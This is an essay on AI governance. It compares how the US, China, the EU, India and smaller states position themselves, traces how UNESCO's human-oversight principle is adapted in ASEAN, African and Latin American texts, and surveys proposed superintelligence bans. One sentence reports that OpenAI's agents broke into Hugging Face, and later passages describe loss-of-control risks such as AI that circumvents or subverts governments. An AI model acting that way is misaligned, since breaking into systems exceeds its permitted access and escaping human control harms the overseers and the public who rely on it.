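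Researchers who defend open development want companies to publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can study, run and change it. Yann LeCun, who shared computer science's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long argued that leaving powerful AI to a few secretive companies is itself dangerous. In July 2026, days before "Pacing the Frontier", nearly every major technology company signed an open letter asking the Trump administration to protect open-source AI, according to The AI Daily Brief. The signatories appealed to a long tradition of learning from existing technologies and improving them.

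Anthropic did not sign. Amodei answered that others could use such models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, though he said Anthropic had never called for banning the models. The two sides have a conflict even if both are acting in good faith. A company can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Regulators with the power to block a release would therefore have more reason to block an open model than an equally capable closed one.

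Opponents of new federal rules also have the antipreneur's usual advantage, since they win if Congress does nothing. Trump and Congress were in no hurry to act after the September appeals (ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026)), and by early December the United States had passed no new law in response.

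## Comparing countries: national identity and positions on AI governance

Campaigners and company executives have taken much the same warnings to Washington, Beijing, Brussels and New Delhi, but the governments have reacted very differently. Constructivists think one reason is that each government has its own idea of what sort of country it leads. Yang, Luengo Palomino and colleagues (2026), in *How national narratives drive AI policy*, argue that American, Chinese and European policies reflect both economic interests and old stories about each people and about what government should do with technology. Realists can answer that these powers also differ in how many chips, AI companies and enemies they have. So the useful cases for comparing the two explanations are those in which identity and interest predict different policies.

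### How scholars infer an identity

Scholars usually infer a country's identity from what its people write. Novels and schoolbooks are useful because their authors were not trying to justify a foreign policy. Checkel's *Constructivism and foreign policy* describes how Ted Hopf reconstructed Soviet and Russian identity from sources ranging from novels to the minutes of Politburo meetings. *The Distribution of Identity and the Future of International Order* (2018), which Hopf co-wrote, covers nine great powers and assesses whether China could lead a rival to the Western order.

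*Identity as a Variable* (Abdelal, Herrera and colleagues, 2006) separates the content of an identity from how far the group agrees on it. The content can include rules for members, shared goals, comparisons with other groups and ways of understanding the world. People in two countries might each see their own country as a leader, but in one of them half the voters might disagree with the other half about what a leader should do.

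Most research on AI uses government strategies, which risks circular reasoning. A scholar might read the EU's AI Act, conclude that the EU sees itself as a defender of rights, and then use this self-image to explain the Act. In *Digital Sovereignty and the EU's Identity Between Technological Innovation and European Values*, Coletti, Ducci and Moro analysed 20 EU documents, including the Act. They labelled passages with codes such as "the EU as a leader" and "the EU as lagging behind", and chose not to examine how EU institutions put these ideas into practice. Their study describes the EU's self-image well, but it is not evidence that this self-image produced the Act.

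One way around the problem is to use the self-image in older texts to predict later decisions. Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues drew on 81 American, Chinese and EU documents published between 2016 and mid-2023, so anyone can compare their descriptions of the three powers with what those powers have done since. They did not study India, but its government published an AI strategy in 2018. The predictions in this table are rough.

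| | Self-image in the older texts | What the self-image predicts | What interest predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A leader under challenge from China | Protects its lead under every president | Writes the world's rules while it is ahead |
| China | A rising power and a developing country | Proposes institutions open to all, and asks for access to technology | Fights export controls and protects its army and companies |
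| European Union | A defender of rights that sets standards | Keeps strict rules even when they hurt | Regulates foreign companies and spares its own |
| India | A voice for developing countries | Sides with the developing majority | Courts investors and keeps its military options |

### The United States: what does a leader owe the others?

American documents from 2016 to 2023 describe China as the main threat to American leadership and Europe as a like-minded partner that is difficult because it regulates so much. The period covers parts of three presidencies, so this self-image is not limited to one party.

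The Trump administration put it more bluntly in July 2025, when the president called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The government's page about the plan, *AI Action Plan*, predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards. In the White House's announcement (2025), Secretary of State Marco Rubio hoped that the world would continue to "run on American technology". On this view, the United States leads by selling technology that other countries depend on, and has little need for treaties. The plan also accuses many international bodies of promoting burdensome regulation and cultural agendas at odds with American values.

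President Biden also wanted America to lead, but he thought leading meant organizing other countries. In October 2023 he signed an order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. His administration then sponsored the UN's first resolution on AI. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

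The balance of power explains this change badly, because it can hardly have shifted between one president's last day and the next one's first. On the new president's first day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that alarmed American officials, but the Republican Party had already promised in July 2024 to repeal the order. Realists would also expect a country that is ahead to write the rules, as the United States did after 1945 and as Biden tried to do. Domestic interests are a better rival explanation. Several technology investors who wanted lighter regulation had backed Trump's campaign, and they might have got it even if nobody in the White House had thought about national identity.

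The change also shows how shallow the earlier agreement with Europe was. Harrison's *International Norm Dynamics of AI Ethics* (2024) compared American and EU documents from 2018 to 2023 and found that the United States had moved substantially towards the European idea of "trustworthy AI" through emulation and competition. Some of this shift happened under Trump, who signed an order on trustworthy AI in federal agencies in December 2020. But Harrison also noted that the United States had adopted only guidelines and principles. A president could drop most of them without Congress's approval.

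Americans still disagree about what leadership requires. On 1 July 2025, three weeks before the plan appeared, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a measure that would have kept states from regulating AI. That September, California passed a law requiring frontier AI companies to publish their safety plans. The Trump administration kept some of Biden's approach, including government tests of frontier models.

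Zehfuss (2001), in *Constructivism and identity*, argues that the constructivism of Alexander Wendt, one of the approach's founders, needs the concept of identity but that the concept also threatens to undermine it. Part of the difficulty is that an identity has to be fairly stable to explain what a country does, but constructivists also think that people keep remaking it. If American identity changes with every election, for example, it would be simpler to explain American policy by who is president.

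The wish to lead is the more stable part, but it is too vague to predict much. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China. It reversed this decision in the summer, and in December Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200. Officials on both sides of the debate were defending American leadership. Those who wanted to block the sales said the chips would help a rival catch up, while those who wanted to allow them said the sales would keep China dependent on American technology.

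Ducci and Lee think that stories about the nation explain the American side of the "tech war" better than the balance of power does. Under President Clinton and his successors, American officials mostly saw trade with China as a way to engage it, but later officials saw that trade as a security threat. Realists reply that China had become much stronger in the meantime. That explains why American officials grew worried, but not the reversals in chip policy within a single year, which look more like the result of bargaining and lobbying.

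### China: great power and developing country

Chinese leaders describe their country as both a responsible great power and the world's largest developing country. In the documents that Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues studied, AI is part of a national "rejuvenation" meant to make China a global AI superpower by 2030. The documents present the United States as the power to catch and overtake. They also stress the danger of isolation and promote partnerships with developing countries as a way to avoid it.

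China's later diplomacy fits this description well. On 26 July 2025, three days after the American plan appeared, Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai. It calls for a central role for the UN, shared open-source technology, and help for developing countries with computing infrastructure and training. Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wanted to base in Shanghai.

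Scholars in China repeat both parts of the self-image. Jin Li, the president of Fudan University, writes in the first issue of a journal from the university's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026) that China is a major participant in AI development and an important contributor to its governance. Li Yan, a researcher at a Chinese foreign policy institute, writes in the same issue that the BRICS group and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation oppose "technological hegemony". The Shanghai city government supports the centre and would gain from hosting the new organization, so these texts are better evidence of the official self-image than of what Chinese officials privately believe.

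The Loop's *US assertiveness, China's globalism, and the emerging AI governance race* contrasts the cooperative language of China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative with the state's tight control of AI inside China. For example, rules in force since August 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". The initiative also demands respect for sovereignty, which in practice means that outsiders should leave such rules alone, so the contrast is not exactly hypocrisy.

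Material interests explain most of China's record on AI governance. American export controls limit its access to advanced chips, which gives it a reason to condemn technological hegemony. Its companies give away powerful open-weight models and want customers in poorer countries. A weaker rival also has good reason to want international limits on the leader, as the Soviet Union did when it proposed banning nuclear weapons. The Chinese government has avoided texts that might restrict it. It stayed out of the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models and abstained in votes on autonomous weapons.

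China's identities as a great power and a developing country can conflict, because a great power should accept heavier duties, while a developing country can ask for exemptions. In September 2025 Li Qiang announced that China would no longer seek new special treatment in World Trade Organization negotiations, though it would still call itself a developing country. Keeping the label after giving up new trade benefits suggests that it has other uses. These are probably diplomatic, since the label puts China on the same side as most of the UN's members. China has not yet faced a similar choice over AI, because its own proposals would place few obligations on it.

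China's motives would be clearer if it overtook the United States in AI. A realist would expect China to become less enthusiastic about UN rules, because they would then bind China most. If Chinese officials really see themselves as responsible partners of the developing world, we would expect them to keep supporting the rules and to accept inspectors in Chinese laboratories too.

Disagreement is also harder to find in China than in the United States. Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues could study only documents that the Chinese government had published, and they report that these documents emphasize economic and social change more than military uses.

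### The European Union: a normative power?

In 2002 the political scientist Ian Manners called the EU a "normative power", meaning that it could "shape conceptions of 'normal'" in world politics. Such a power changes what other governments consider acceptable, rather than using armies or money as an ordinary great power does. Manners said the EU promotes values including peace, liberty, democracy, human rights and the rule of law. His main example was its campaign against the death penalty, which brought it no obvious material benefit.

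EU officials applied the same self-image to AI. In 2018 the European Commission's research centre wrote that for the EU AI was "not so much a question of winning or losing a race" as of using it in line with European values. Coletti and colleagues found that EU documents define European AI largely by contrast with a Chinese state that uses AI to control people and an American market that develops it without restriction. Schmid, Pham and Ferl (2024) call the EU's role as a norm entrepreneur "self-appointed". The Carnegie Endowment (2024) sees a notable gap between the EU's hopes of leading in AI and its achievements, given its small digital industry and modest investments.

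Other countries may copy EU rules without sharing EU values. The law professor Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for the way companies follow EU standards worldwide because they want access to the EU's large market and prefer to make one version of a product. Normative power and market power can therefore lead to the same laws abroad. A researcher could distinguish the two by looking for countries that copied the AI Act although they sell little to Europe.

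An interest-based explanation of the AI Act is that strict rules are easy to support when foreigners make most of the products. The negotiations provided early support for this explanation. In November 2023, when negotiators were close to agreement, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the general models behind chatbots and proposed codes of conduct instead. France had a promising AI company, Mistral, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. But the European Parliament insisted on binding rules, and the final Act included them. So governments with companies to protect followed their interests, while the EU as a whole acted more in line with its self-image.

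### What the EU's delay says about its identity

The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess borrowers, were supposed to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2025 executives of more than forty European companies asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause or grace period, but in November the Commission proposed a delay. The National Law Review reported that the amendment, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. The amendment postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028.

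If competitiveness outweighed an unchanged self-image, officials would likely have treated the delay as regrettable but necessary and left the rules mostly unchanged. If the self-image was changing, they would likely have started to describe regulation as a burden and winning as a goal. Evidence of this shift would be stronger if it came before they changed the law.

Some evidence fits the first explanation. The Commission gave a practical reason for the delay: the technical standards companies needed to follow the rules were not ready. The amendment postponed the high-risk rules but did not abolish them, and it added a ban on apps that make fake nude images of real people. The ban began to apply this month, but it is only weak evidence of a commitment to rights, because hardly any reputable European company loses money by it.

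There is also evidence that the self-image had begun to change. In February 2025 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, told the Paris summit that the AI race was far from over and that global leadership was "still up for grabs", a very different message from the 2018 statement. The same week, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive, a proposed law to help people harmed by AI win compensation. Coletti and colleagues attribute the withdrawal partly to American interests. These events came nine months before the Commission proposed the delay. This order is consistent with a new self-image having led to the new policy, but fear of falling behind could have caused both the speech and the delay.

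The change is also smaller than it looks, because Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues found that competitiveness was already central to EU documents before mid-2023, with trustworthy AI as a kind of European trademark. Officials had hoped that strict rules would help European companies by making people trust their products. They seem to have lost confidence in this idea but kept both trustworthy AI and competitiveness as goals, now with competitiveness first. The delay is therefore fairly good evidence that interests determine when the EU accepts the drawbacks of acting on its principles, and much weaker evidence that it has stopped believing in them. A second postponement in 2027, if the technical standards were ready by then, would be hard to reconcile with the EU's old self-image.

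### India: a voice for developing countries

The text analysis in LSE Business Review's *How countries write their AI futures* found that national strategies combine priorities in more varied ways than is implied by the usual choice between American, European and Chinese models. India's policy, for instance, combines an opposition to regulation similar to America's and an emphasis on public infrastructure similar to China's with its own message about poor countries.

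In 2018 the Indian government's policy institute, NITI Aayog, published an AI strategy under the slogan "AI for All". The institute wanted India to be an "AI garage" for 40 percent of the world, building cheap tools that would also work in other developing countries. India later made leadership of developing countries a general theme of its foreign policy. In January 2023 it invited 125 countries to an online Voice of Global South Summit, and that September, as chair of the G20, it secured membership in the group for the African Union.

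Given this self-image, India can be expected to talk more about access to AI than about its dangers, and to object to rules that keep latecomers out. India did so at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first of the series in a developing country, where working groups dealt with subjects such as skills, inclusion and shared computing resources. It had also co-chaired the Paris summit a year earlier, as de Roucy-Rochegonde mentions. At home, the government offers researchers and start-ups subsidized computing power.

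India's interests also predict nearly all of this. It has a huge software industry but no company at the frontier, so it would benefit greatly from cheap access to frontier AI. In late 2025 Google promised to invest $15 billion there and Microsoft $17.5 billion, which gave the government a reason not to alarm American companies just before the summit. India's AI guidelines of November 2025 propose no new AI law and include the principle "innovation over restraint".

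In the UN's first vote on autonomous weapons, in 2023, India's security interests outweighed its identity as a voice for the developing world. A large majority of developing countries voted yes, but India, which has disputed borders with two nuclear powers, China and Pakistan, voted no. Indian diplomats said that the talks belonged in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where India has a veto.

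India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Later that year, the Indian politician Jaswant Singh called the treaty's special treatment of five nuclear powers "nuclear apartheid". The objection was popular in many developing countries, and it also suited the Indian government, which wanted nuclear weapons. Indian officials would probably object in similar terms to an AI treaty that preserved the American and Chinese lead.

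### Norway, Finland and Singapore

Some smaller states see themselves as mediators. Norway hosted secret talks between Israelis and Palestinians in 1993 and helped broker Colombia's peace agreement in 2016. Negotiators also settled the text of the landmine treaty in Oslo. Jonas Gahr Støre's campaign for the Call for Control was therefore familiar work for Norwegian diplomats. Hallas (2026) notes in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* that the Call echoes Anthropic's earlier proposal for a global body.

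Norway has no frontier AI company to protect, but its government invests the country's oil wealth in a fund that owns more than one percent of Nvidia and large stakes in Microsoft and Google's parent company. These holdings give Norway some financial reason not to seek regulation of these companies. A call for mandatory testing is unlikely to lower their share prices much, though, so making one despite the holdings is only weak evidence that national identity shapes Norway's position.

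Finland hosted the 1975 summit that produced the Helsinki Accords, a landmark Cold War agreement between East and West. President Alexander Stubb now describes his foreign policy as "values-based realism". Finland's actions in 2026 reflected both values and realism. It left the landmine treaty in January because it feared Russia, and in September it helped launch the Call, which required no such sacrifice.

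Singapore's 2023 national AI strategy presents the country as a trusted hub, according to Yang's *Transnational AI Ethics*. In May 2025, Singapore published the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for AI safety drawn up with scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere. Singapore depends on trade with both powers and would suffer badly if they forced it to choose, so it has a strong reason to be useful to both. Its leaders may also sincerely believe in mediation, but they have not yet had to mediate when doing so would seriously harm Singapore.

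## Comparing regions: how global AI principles are adapted and disputed

Most governments, unlike those of Singapore and Norway, cannot hope to mediate between great powers. They adopted UNESCO's principles on AI ethics in 2021 and then had to decide, often with their neighbours, what to do with them at home. Governments in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America have since drawn on the principles to write quite different documents.

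### Borrowing a norm and changing it

In *How Ideas Spread*, the political scientist Amitav Acharya argues that researchers focus too much on the campaigners who teach norms and too little on the people they try to teach. He uses the term localization for how those people rebuild an outside norm to fit their existing beliefs and practices. The idea comes from historians of Southeast Asia. Early kings there sought out Hindu ideas about universal sovereignty to look more powerful, but kept the older belief that a ruler has an inborn spiritual energy.

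Acharya describes four stages:

1. Local officials and experts resist the norm. They doubt that it is useful, or fear that it will undermine their own way of doing things.
2. Some respected local people begin to promote it as a help to existing institutions. They will probably fail if others see them as tools of foreigners.
3. They prune the norm by dropping the parts that clash with local beliefs, and graft the rest onto a norm that people already accept.
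4. They build new institutions or practices on the mixture, and some of the older local beliefs gain recognition abroad.

His main example is about security. Between 1986 and 1990, Soviet, Canadian and Australian leaders proposed an Asian version of the conference in which Europe's Cold War blocs discussed security. ASEAN's members disliked the idea because the European version involved binding duties and inspections, while they preferred informal talks and did not interfere in each other's affairs. A network of regional think tanks then helped to recast "common security" as "cooperative security", which kept the principle that everyone should take part but dropped the legal obligations and the link with domestic politics. This led in 1994 to the ASEAN Regional Forum, which China, Russia and the United States joined but which ASEAN, then a group of six countries, led.

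A few years later, some ASEAN governments proposed "flexible engagement", a mild local version of humanitarian intervention, with almost no success. Acharya points out that we would expect the opposite results if power were the explanation, since intervention suited the policies of powerful states better and the United States had at first opposed a regional security forum.

A simpler explanation is that governments accepted the idea that raised their status and rejected the one that exposed them to criticism. Acharya partly agrees, because he expects people to localize a norm when it adds to their authority. His theory also predicts what the borrowed norm will look like. Its weakness is that a researcher can nearly always find some local belief that a successful norm happens to fit.

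Localization is most likely when people think their existing norms are inadequate but not harmful. If they already think a local norm is wrong, they may replace it entirely. Chinese reformers had turned against foot-binding for their own reasons, so the foreign campaign against it succeeded. In Kenya in the 1930s, a campaign against female circumcision failed because nationalists saw the practice as part of their identity.

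Weaker states also make rules of their own. Acharya (2011), in *Norm Subsidiarity and Regional Orders*, uses the term subsidiarity for local actors creating rules to protect their autonomy from domination, neglect or abuse by more powerful ones. At the Bandung conference of Asian and African states in 1955, for example, India's Jawaharlal Nehru and other leaders promoted a norm against joining Cold War alliances. Subsidiarity is aimed at how outsiders behave, unlike localization, in which people change an outside rule for use at home.

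### Disputing whether a norm is right, or only what it requires

The political scientist Antje Wiener (2017), in *A Theory of Contestation*, expects people from different countries to disagree about norms because they bring different experience to them. Contestation includes objecting to a norm, such as by refusing to carry it out, and critically discussing what it should mean. Wiener (2020), in *The Concept of Contestation of Norms*, calls objection reactive contestation and critical discussion, which is less common, proactive contestation.

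Wiener also sorts norms by how broad they are. Human oversight of AI is a fundamental norm, with wide moral appeal and very little detail. Matching the amount of oversight to the risk is an organizing principle. The EU's AI Act also contains what she would call a standard, which requires, with some exceptions, that two people confirm a match from remote face recognition before anyone acts on it. She expects the most dispute over fundamental norms, because each step in carrying them out gives people something new to disagree about.

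She also asks who gets to object. Fishers, for example, can only obey or break a quota, while governments can argue over the text of the fisheries treaty. Access was uneven for AI too. The *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021) records that 48 member states sent UNESCO written comments on its draft in late 2020, about a quarter of the 193 that later adopted it. The others could still speak at meetings, and some may have had no objections.

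Governments can dispute a norm's validity, meaning whether it should exist, or its application, meaning what it requires in a particular case. A government that wanted to let AI run without any human control would be disputing the validity of human oversight. One that asked whether a driverless car needs somebody at the wheel would be disputing its application. Disputes about application can strengthen a norm by making it more precise, while disputes about validity are more likely to weaken it. But a government that finds an exception for every case has in effect rejected the norm without admitting it, and open rejection may even do less damage than that. Duck of Minerva's *Indeterminacy, Uncertain Contexts and the Dual Nature of Norms* argues that open rejection can help to settle what a norm means, because governments nearly always explain why they refuse to follow it.

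### Southeast Asia: principles without obligations

ASEAN's Guide on AI Governance and Ethics (2024) lists UNESCO's recommendation and the EU's ethics guidelines among the texts consulted in drafting it. All three include principles such as transparency, fairness and privacy. UNESCO lists human rights first among its values, but none of ASEAN's seven principles is named after them. The ASEAN guide is voluntary and does not cover military uses. It advises companies to consider local norms, since a product acceptable in one member country may offend people in another.

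This looks like pruning. The drafters also grafted the global principles onto a local framework, taking the guide's three levels of human involvement from one that Singapore had published a few years earlier. Singapore fits Acharya's description of a respected insider who promotes an outside idea.

The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *ASEAN Issues Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* contrasts ASEAN's voluntary guide with the enforceable duties in the EU's AI Act. A constructivist would attribute the difference to ASEAN's habit of informal, non-legal cooperation. But ASEAN also wants investment. Reuters reported in October 2023 that the draft had gone to Meta, IBM and Google for comment, and The ASEAN Magazine's *The ASEAN Economic Community Digest* calls the finished guide "business-friendly". Either motive would lead ASEAN to choose a voluntary guide, so we cannot infer from the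 guide which mattered more.

ASEAN's (2025) supplement on generative AI fits localization less well. In Acharya's fourth stage, ASEAN should be winning recognition for its own approach. Instead, the supplement recommends alignment with the OECD and with American and international standards bodies, to avoid fragmentation and help trade. It is most local on language. Western models often perform poorly in the region's languages, so the supplement praises local models such as Singapore's SEA-LION and Vietnam's PhoGPT, trained on 102 billion words of Vietnamese text.

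Vietnam has since moved from voluntary guidance to a binding AI law, which its National Assembly passed in December 2025 and which took effect in March 2026. The law is evidence against the idea that Southeast Asian governments dislike binding rules as such. It doesn't contradict Acharya, because the norm he describes is about how ASEAN's members treat each other, and a government can respect its neighbours' independence while regulating its own companies strictly.

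### Africa: local first

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) presents AI as a driving force for economic change and "cultural renaissance". It ties AI to Agenda 2063, the union's long-term plan for the continent. Ministers from member states endorsed the strategy in Accra in July 2024. In *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, Akana and King'ori expect it to guide countries that are writing national rules. According to the OECD, the strategy includes fifteen areas of action between 2025 and 2030, an index of how ready African countries are for AI, and a review in 2027.

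DFS Ethiopia Hub's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) quotes four of the strategy's principles: "Local First", "People-centered", "Human Rights and Human Dignity" and "Ethics and Transparency". The last three would fit easily into UNESCO's text. "Local First" is closer to subsidiarity, since it concerns Africa's position relative to the foreign companies that supply most of its AI. CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Kenya, similarly argues that African values and experience call for home-grown rules.

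African governments took this further in Kigali in April 2025, when 49 of them endorsed a declaration that called for a $60 billion AI fund and control over the continent's data. The fund, like much else in African governments' AI strategies, is still largely an ambition. An interest-based explanation also fits the declaration well, because buyers who depend on a few foreign sellers want bargaining power. The constructivist explanation would be stronger if African governments turned down a cheap foreign system because it ignored local values.

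African officials propose AI principles as well as adapting those written by others. In February 2021, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the African Union's human rights body, adopted a resolution calling for "meaningful human control" over AI to become a human rights principle. UNESCO adopted its recommendation on the ethics of AI nine months later.

### Latin America: a shared declaration and separate laws

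In October 2023 about twenty Latin American and Caribbean governments met in Santiago at a summit that Chile organized with UNESCO and the regional development bank CAF. They signed a declaration that took UNESCO's recommendation as its guide. A second summit in Montevideo a year later added a roadmap. Of the three regions, Latin America has changed the global principles least in its joint texts, and has adapted them mostly in national laws.

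Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house. The bill sorts AI by risk, much as the EU does, so the EU's influence explains part of it. But its rules on human review continue an older Brazilian debate. Brazil's 2018 data protection law originally let people ask for a human to review an automated decision. The government removed the requirement that the reviewer be human, and a presidential veto in 2019 kept it out. The AI bill would bring human review back for high-risk systems. Supporters could therefore present human review, a global principle, as the return of a right that the 2018 law originally included.

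Peru passed a law in 2023 to promote AI and issued detailed rules under that law in September 2025. The rules prohibit some uses of AI, including autonomous lethal capability in civilian life.

### Following human oversight from text to text

The two paragraphs on human oversight in UNESCO's recommendation require that it always be possible to hold a person or legal entity responsible for an AI system. Oversight includes "inclusive public oversight" as well as checks by individuals. People may hand over control to AI systems "in limited contexts", but always keep final responsibility. As a rule, "life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems".

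The table compares these points with the later texts. The Brazilian and Peruvian wording is translated.

| Text | Operative words | Kept | Dropped or weakened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN, 2024 | "human accountability and control" | Somebody answers for the system | Public oversight; the rule on life and death | Three levels of involvement, the lowest "without the option of human override" |
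| ASEAN, 2025 | "human accountability and control" | The same | The same | Responsibility shared among developers, suppliers and users |
| African Union, 2024 | "People-centered"; "Human Rights and Human Dignity" | Rights and dignity | Oversight as a principle of its own, at least by name | "Local First" |
| Brazil's Senate bill, 2024 | "effective and adequate human oversight and determination" | UNESCO's heading, almost word for word | Little in the principle itself | A right to human review of high-risk decisions |
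| Peru's rules, 2025 | A ban on "autonomous lethal capability" in civilian life | Part of the rule on life and death | Military uses | Legal force |

Suppose a bank's software refuses somebody a loan. Under UNESCO's text, a person or company must be answerable for the refusal. ASEAN advises the bank to estimate how likely and how serious a wrongful refusal would be. If the bank rates both as low, it may let the software decide without anyone being able to overrule it. Under Brazil's bill, the applicant could ask for a person to review the decision if the software counted as high-risk. An African official who put "Local First" might begin by asking whether software trained on foreign borrowers is reliable for local ones.

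All these officials could truthfully say that they believe in human oversight. But the bank decides how much oversight there is under ASEAN's guide, while Brazil's bill gives the customer some say. The officials therefore mean different things by the same words, and the most important difference is over who can insist on a human decision. A count of countries that have endorsed human oversight would not show this.

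None of the three regions disputes the validity of human oversight, but ASEAN disputes how to apply it. Its guide is more candid than UNESCO's text about driverless cars, which may have to make a life-and-death decision in a fraction of a second. UNESCO's qualifier "as a rule" leaves it unclear whether such cars are acceptable. ASEAN says it would be impractical for a person to approve each decision, but asks developers to make it easy for a human driver to take over.

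### Does adaptation strengthen a norm or empty it?

One way to judge an adapted norm is to check whether it still forbids what the original forbids. ASEAN's guide does fairly well for dangerous systems, where it advises people to keep full control and warns that they may get used to clicking "approve". It does worse where the risk is hard to foresee, because the company that profits from a system also estimates its risk. Companies described in the guide do practise oversight. The accounting firm EY, for example, sorts its AI models into three tiers of risk. But these companies agreed to serve as good examples, and they may have had such procedures before ASEAN wrote the guide.

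Brazil's version would strengthen the norm if it became law, because it would give people a right they can use against a bank or a government office. Peru's ban is narrower than UNESCO's rule on life and death, but it is binding. The African strategy is harder to judge before its 2027 review. "People-centered" could mean almost anything, though a country with few regulators may reasonably want to train some before it promises close oversight.

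On this evidence, adaptation strengthens a norm when it assigns a duty to a specific party and weakens it when it leaves the duty to the discretion of the people that duty is supposed to restrain, and the same document can do both.

A different worry is that regions will create rival norms and stop sharing any. *Alternate Norms* argues that claiming that liberal norms are universal provokes resistance, and that regional powers then use regional organizations to build parallel norms and institutions. The AI texts contain little evidence of this so far. ASEAN cites UNESCO and the EU, and the governments that met in Santiago openly relied on UNESCO.

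ASEAN's treatment of loss of control is the clearest case of adaptation making a norm too weak. The 2025 supplement mentions self-improving systems that might pursue goals harmful to people, but lists them among risks "for future consideration" and reports a broad consensus that current technology cannot pose such risks. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. ASEAN countries mostly use models built elsewhere, so they had reason to worry first about deepfakes and biased software, but a frontier system could harm them wherever it was built.

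### Can a strict prohibition vary from place to place?

Regional differences in a rule do little harm to other regions when the rule's effects are mostly local. If Thailand requires less oversight of loan software than Brazil does, Thai borrowers bear most of the consequences. But when a rule prohibits building something that could harm everybody, everyone's safety depends on the loosest version. Suppose four regions limit the computing power a company may use to train one model to 1 unit, and a fifth region sets the limit at 10. A company that can move its work to the fifth region can use 10 units despite the stricter limits elsewhere.

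A loose rule matters less in a region that lacks the means to build what a global limit forbids. Few countries have those means today, but companies can rent computers abroad, and Malaysia, for example, has become a major site for data centres. A country with no frontier AI company could therefore still weaken the limit.

Governments' reasons for forbidding an act can safely differ, and probably have to if the norm is to spread widely. A bishop might object to uncontrollable AI because it offends human dignity, and an African minister because foreigners would own it. Countries can also choose their own inspectors and penalties, as they already do with human cloning. Their laws still differ on research with cloned embryos, but very few governments defend cloning a baby.

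In Wiener's terms, a strict prohibition can allow variation in the reasons for it and in some of the standards that enforce it, as long as everyone agrees on what it forbids. Acharya's theory suggests that this will be difficult, because local officials usually want to prune the parts of a norm that restrict them most.

Singapore has accepted both a flexible norm of human oversight and a stricter one. It supplied the three levels of oversight in ASEAN's guide, the lowest of which allows no human override. In September 2026 it also signed the call for frontier AI to remain under human control. The two positions are compatible if the lowest level applies only to systems like shopping recommendations, ASEAN's example. But the guide lets companies rate the systems they use, and a company might rate a powerful AI agent as low-risk.

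## Reasoning from precedent: could building uncontrollable superintelligence become taboo?

Legislators have begun to define what a ban on superintelligence would cover. In September 2026, they introduced bills to ban it in Britain and the United States. Researchers and campaigners have also proposed treaties.

### Where the proposals draw the line

The campaign group ControlAI drafted the British bill, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. This definition is close to loss of control, but it depends on what the system could do, not on whether it obeys. An obedient system that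 could defeat the British army would also be illegal, even if the army owned it, because the ban also binds the government.

Nobody could safely test for this, so the bill also covers steps that could lead to it. Developers would have to take precautions against making AI systems better at hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money or developing dangerous technology. Major suppliers of AI computing power would have to record who uses it, though the bill sets no cap. The bill would also ban automated AI research, in which an AI system shapes the aims or methods without a person approving them before each stage. A company could arguably comply by having an engineer give that approval routinely, without reviewing the work.

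The American bill, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines what it would ban mainly by capability. It covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes the first test as *exceeding* human ability. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI's president said that the company's new model, Astra, might count as artificial general intelligence (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). That term usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work, so Astra might be illegal under the bill's wording but legal under Cappelletti's.

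The American bill also outlaws any system with at least one of six "precursor" traits, as Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Reason objects that the sponsors themselves say today's models can automate such research, so the bill would outlaw AI that companies already have. That seems a fair reading. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. The existing bill mentions that term once and does not define it.

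Other proposals set a limit on computing power, which is easier to measure, though someone still has to choose the limit. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty that would forbid training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute had proposed a cap of 10²⁷ earlier that year. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023. MIRI's cap is one-twentieth of that figure, and Aguirre's is 50 times that figure.

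A second American bill, from March 2026, would stop construction of large AI data centres. According to *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), these include sites that draw more than 20 megawatts and use certain specialized equipment.

| Proposal | Where the main line falls | Weak spot |
|---|---|---|
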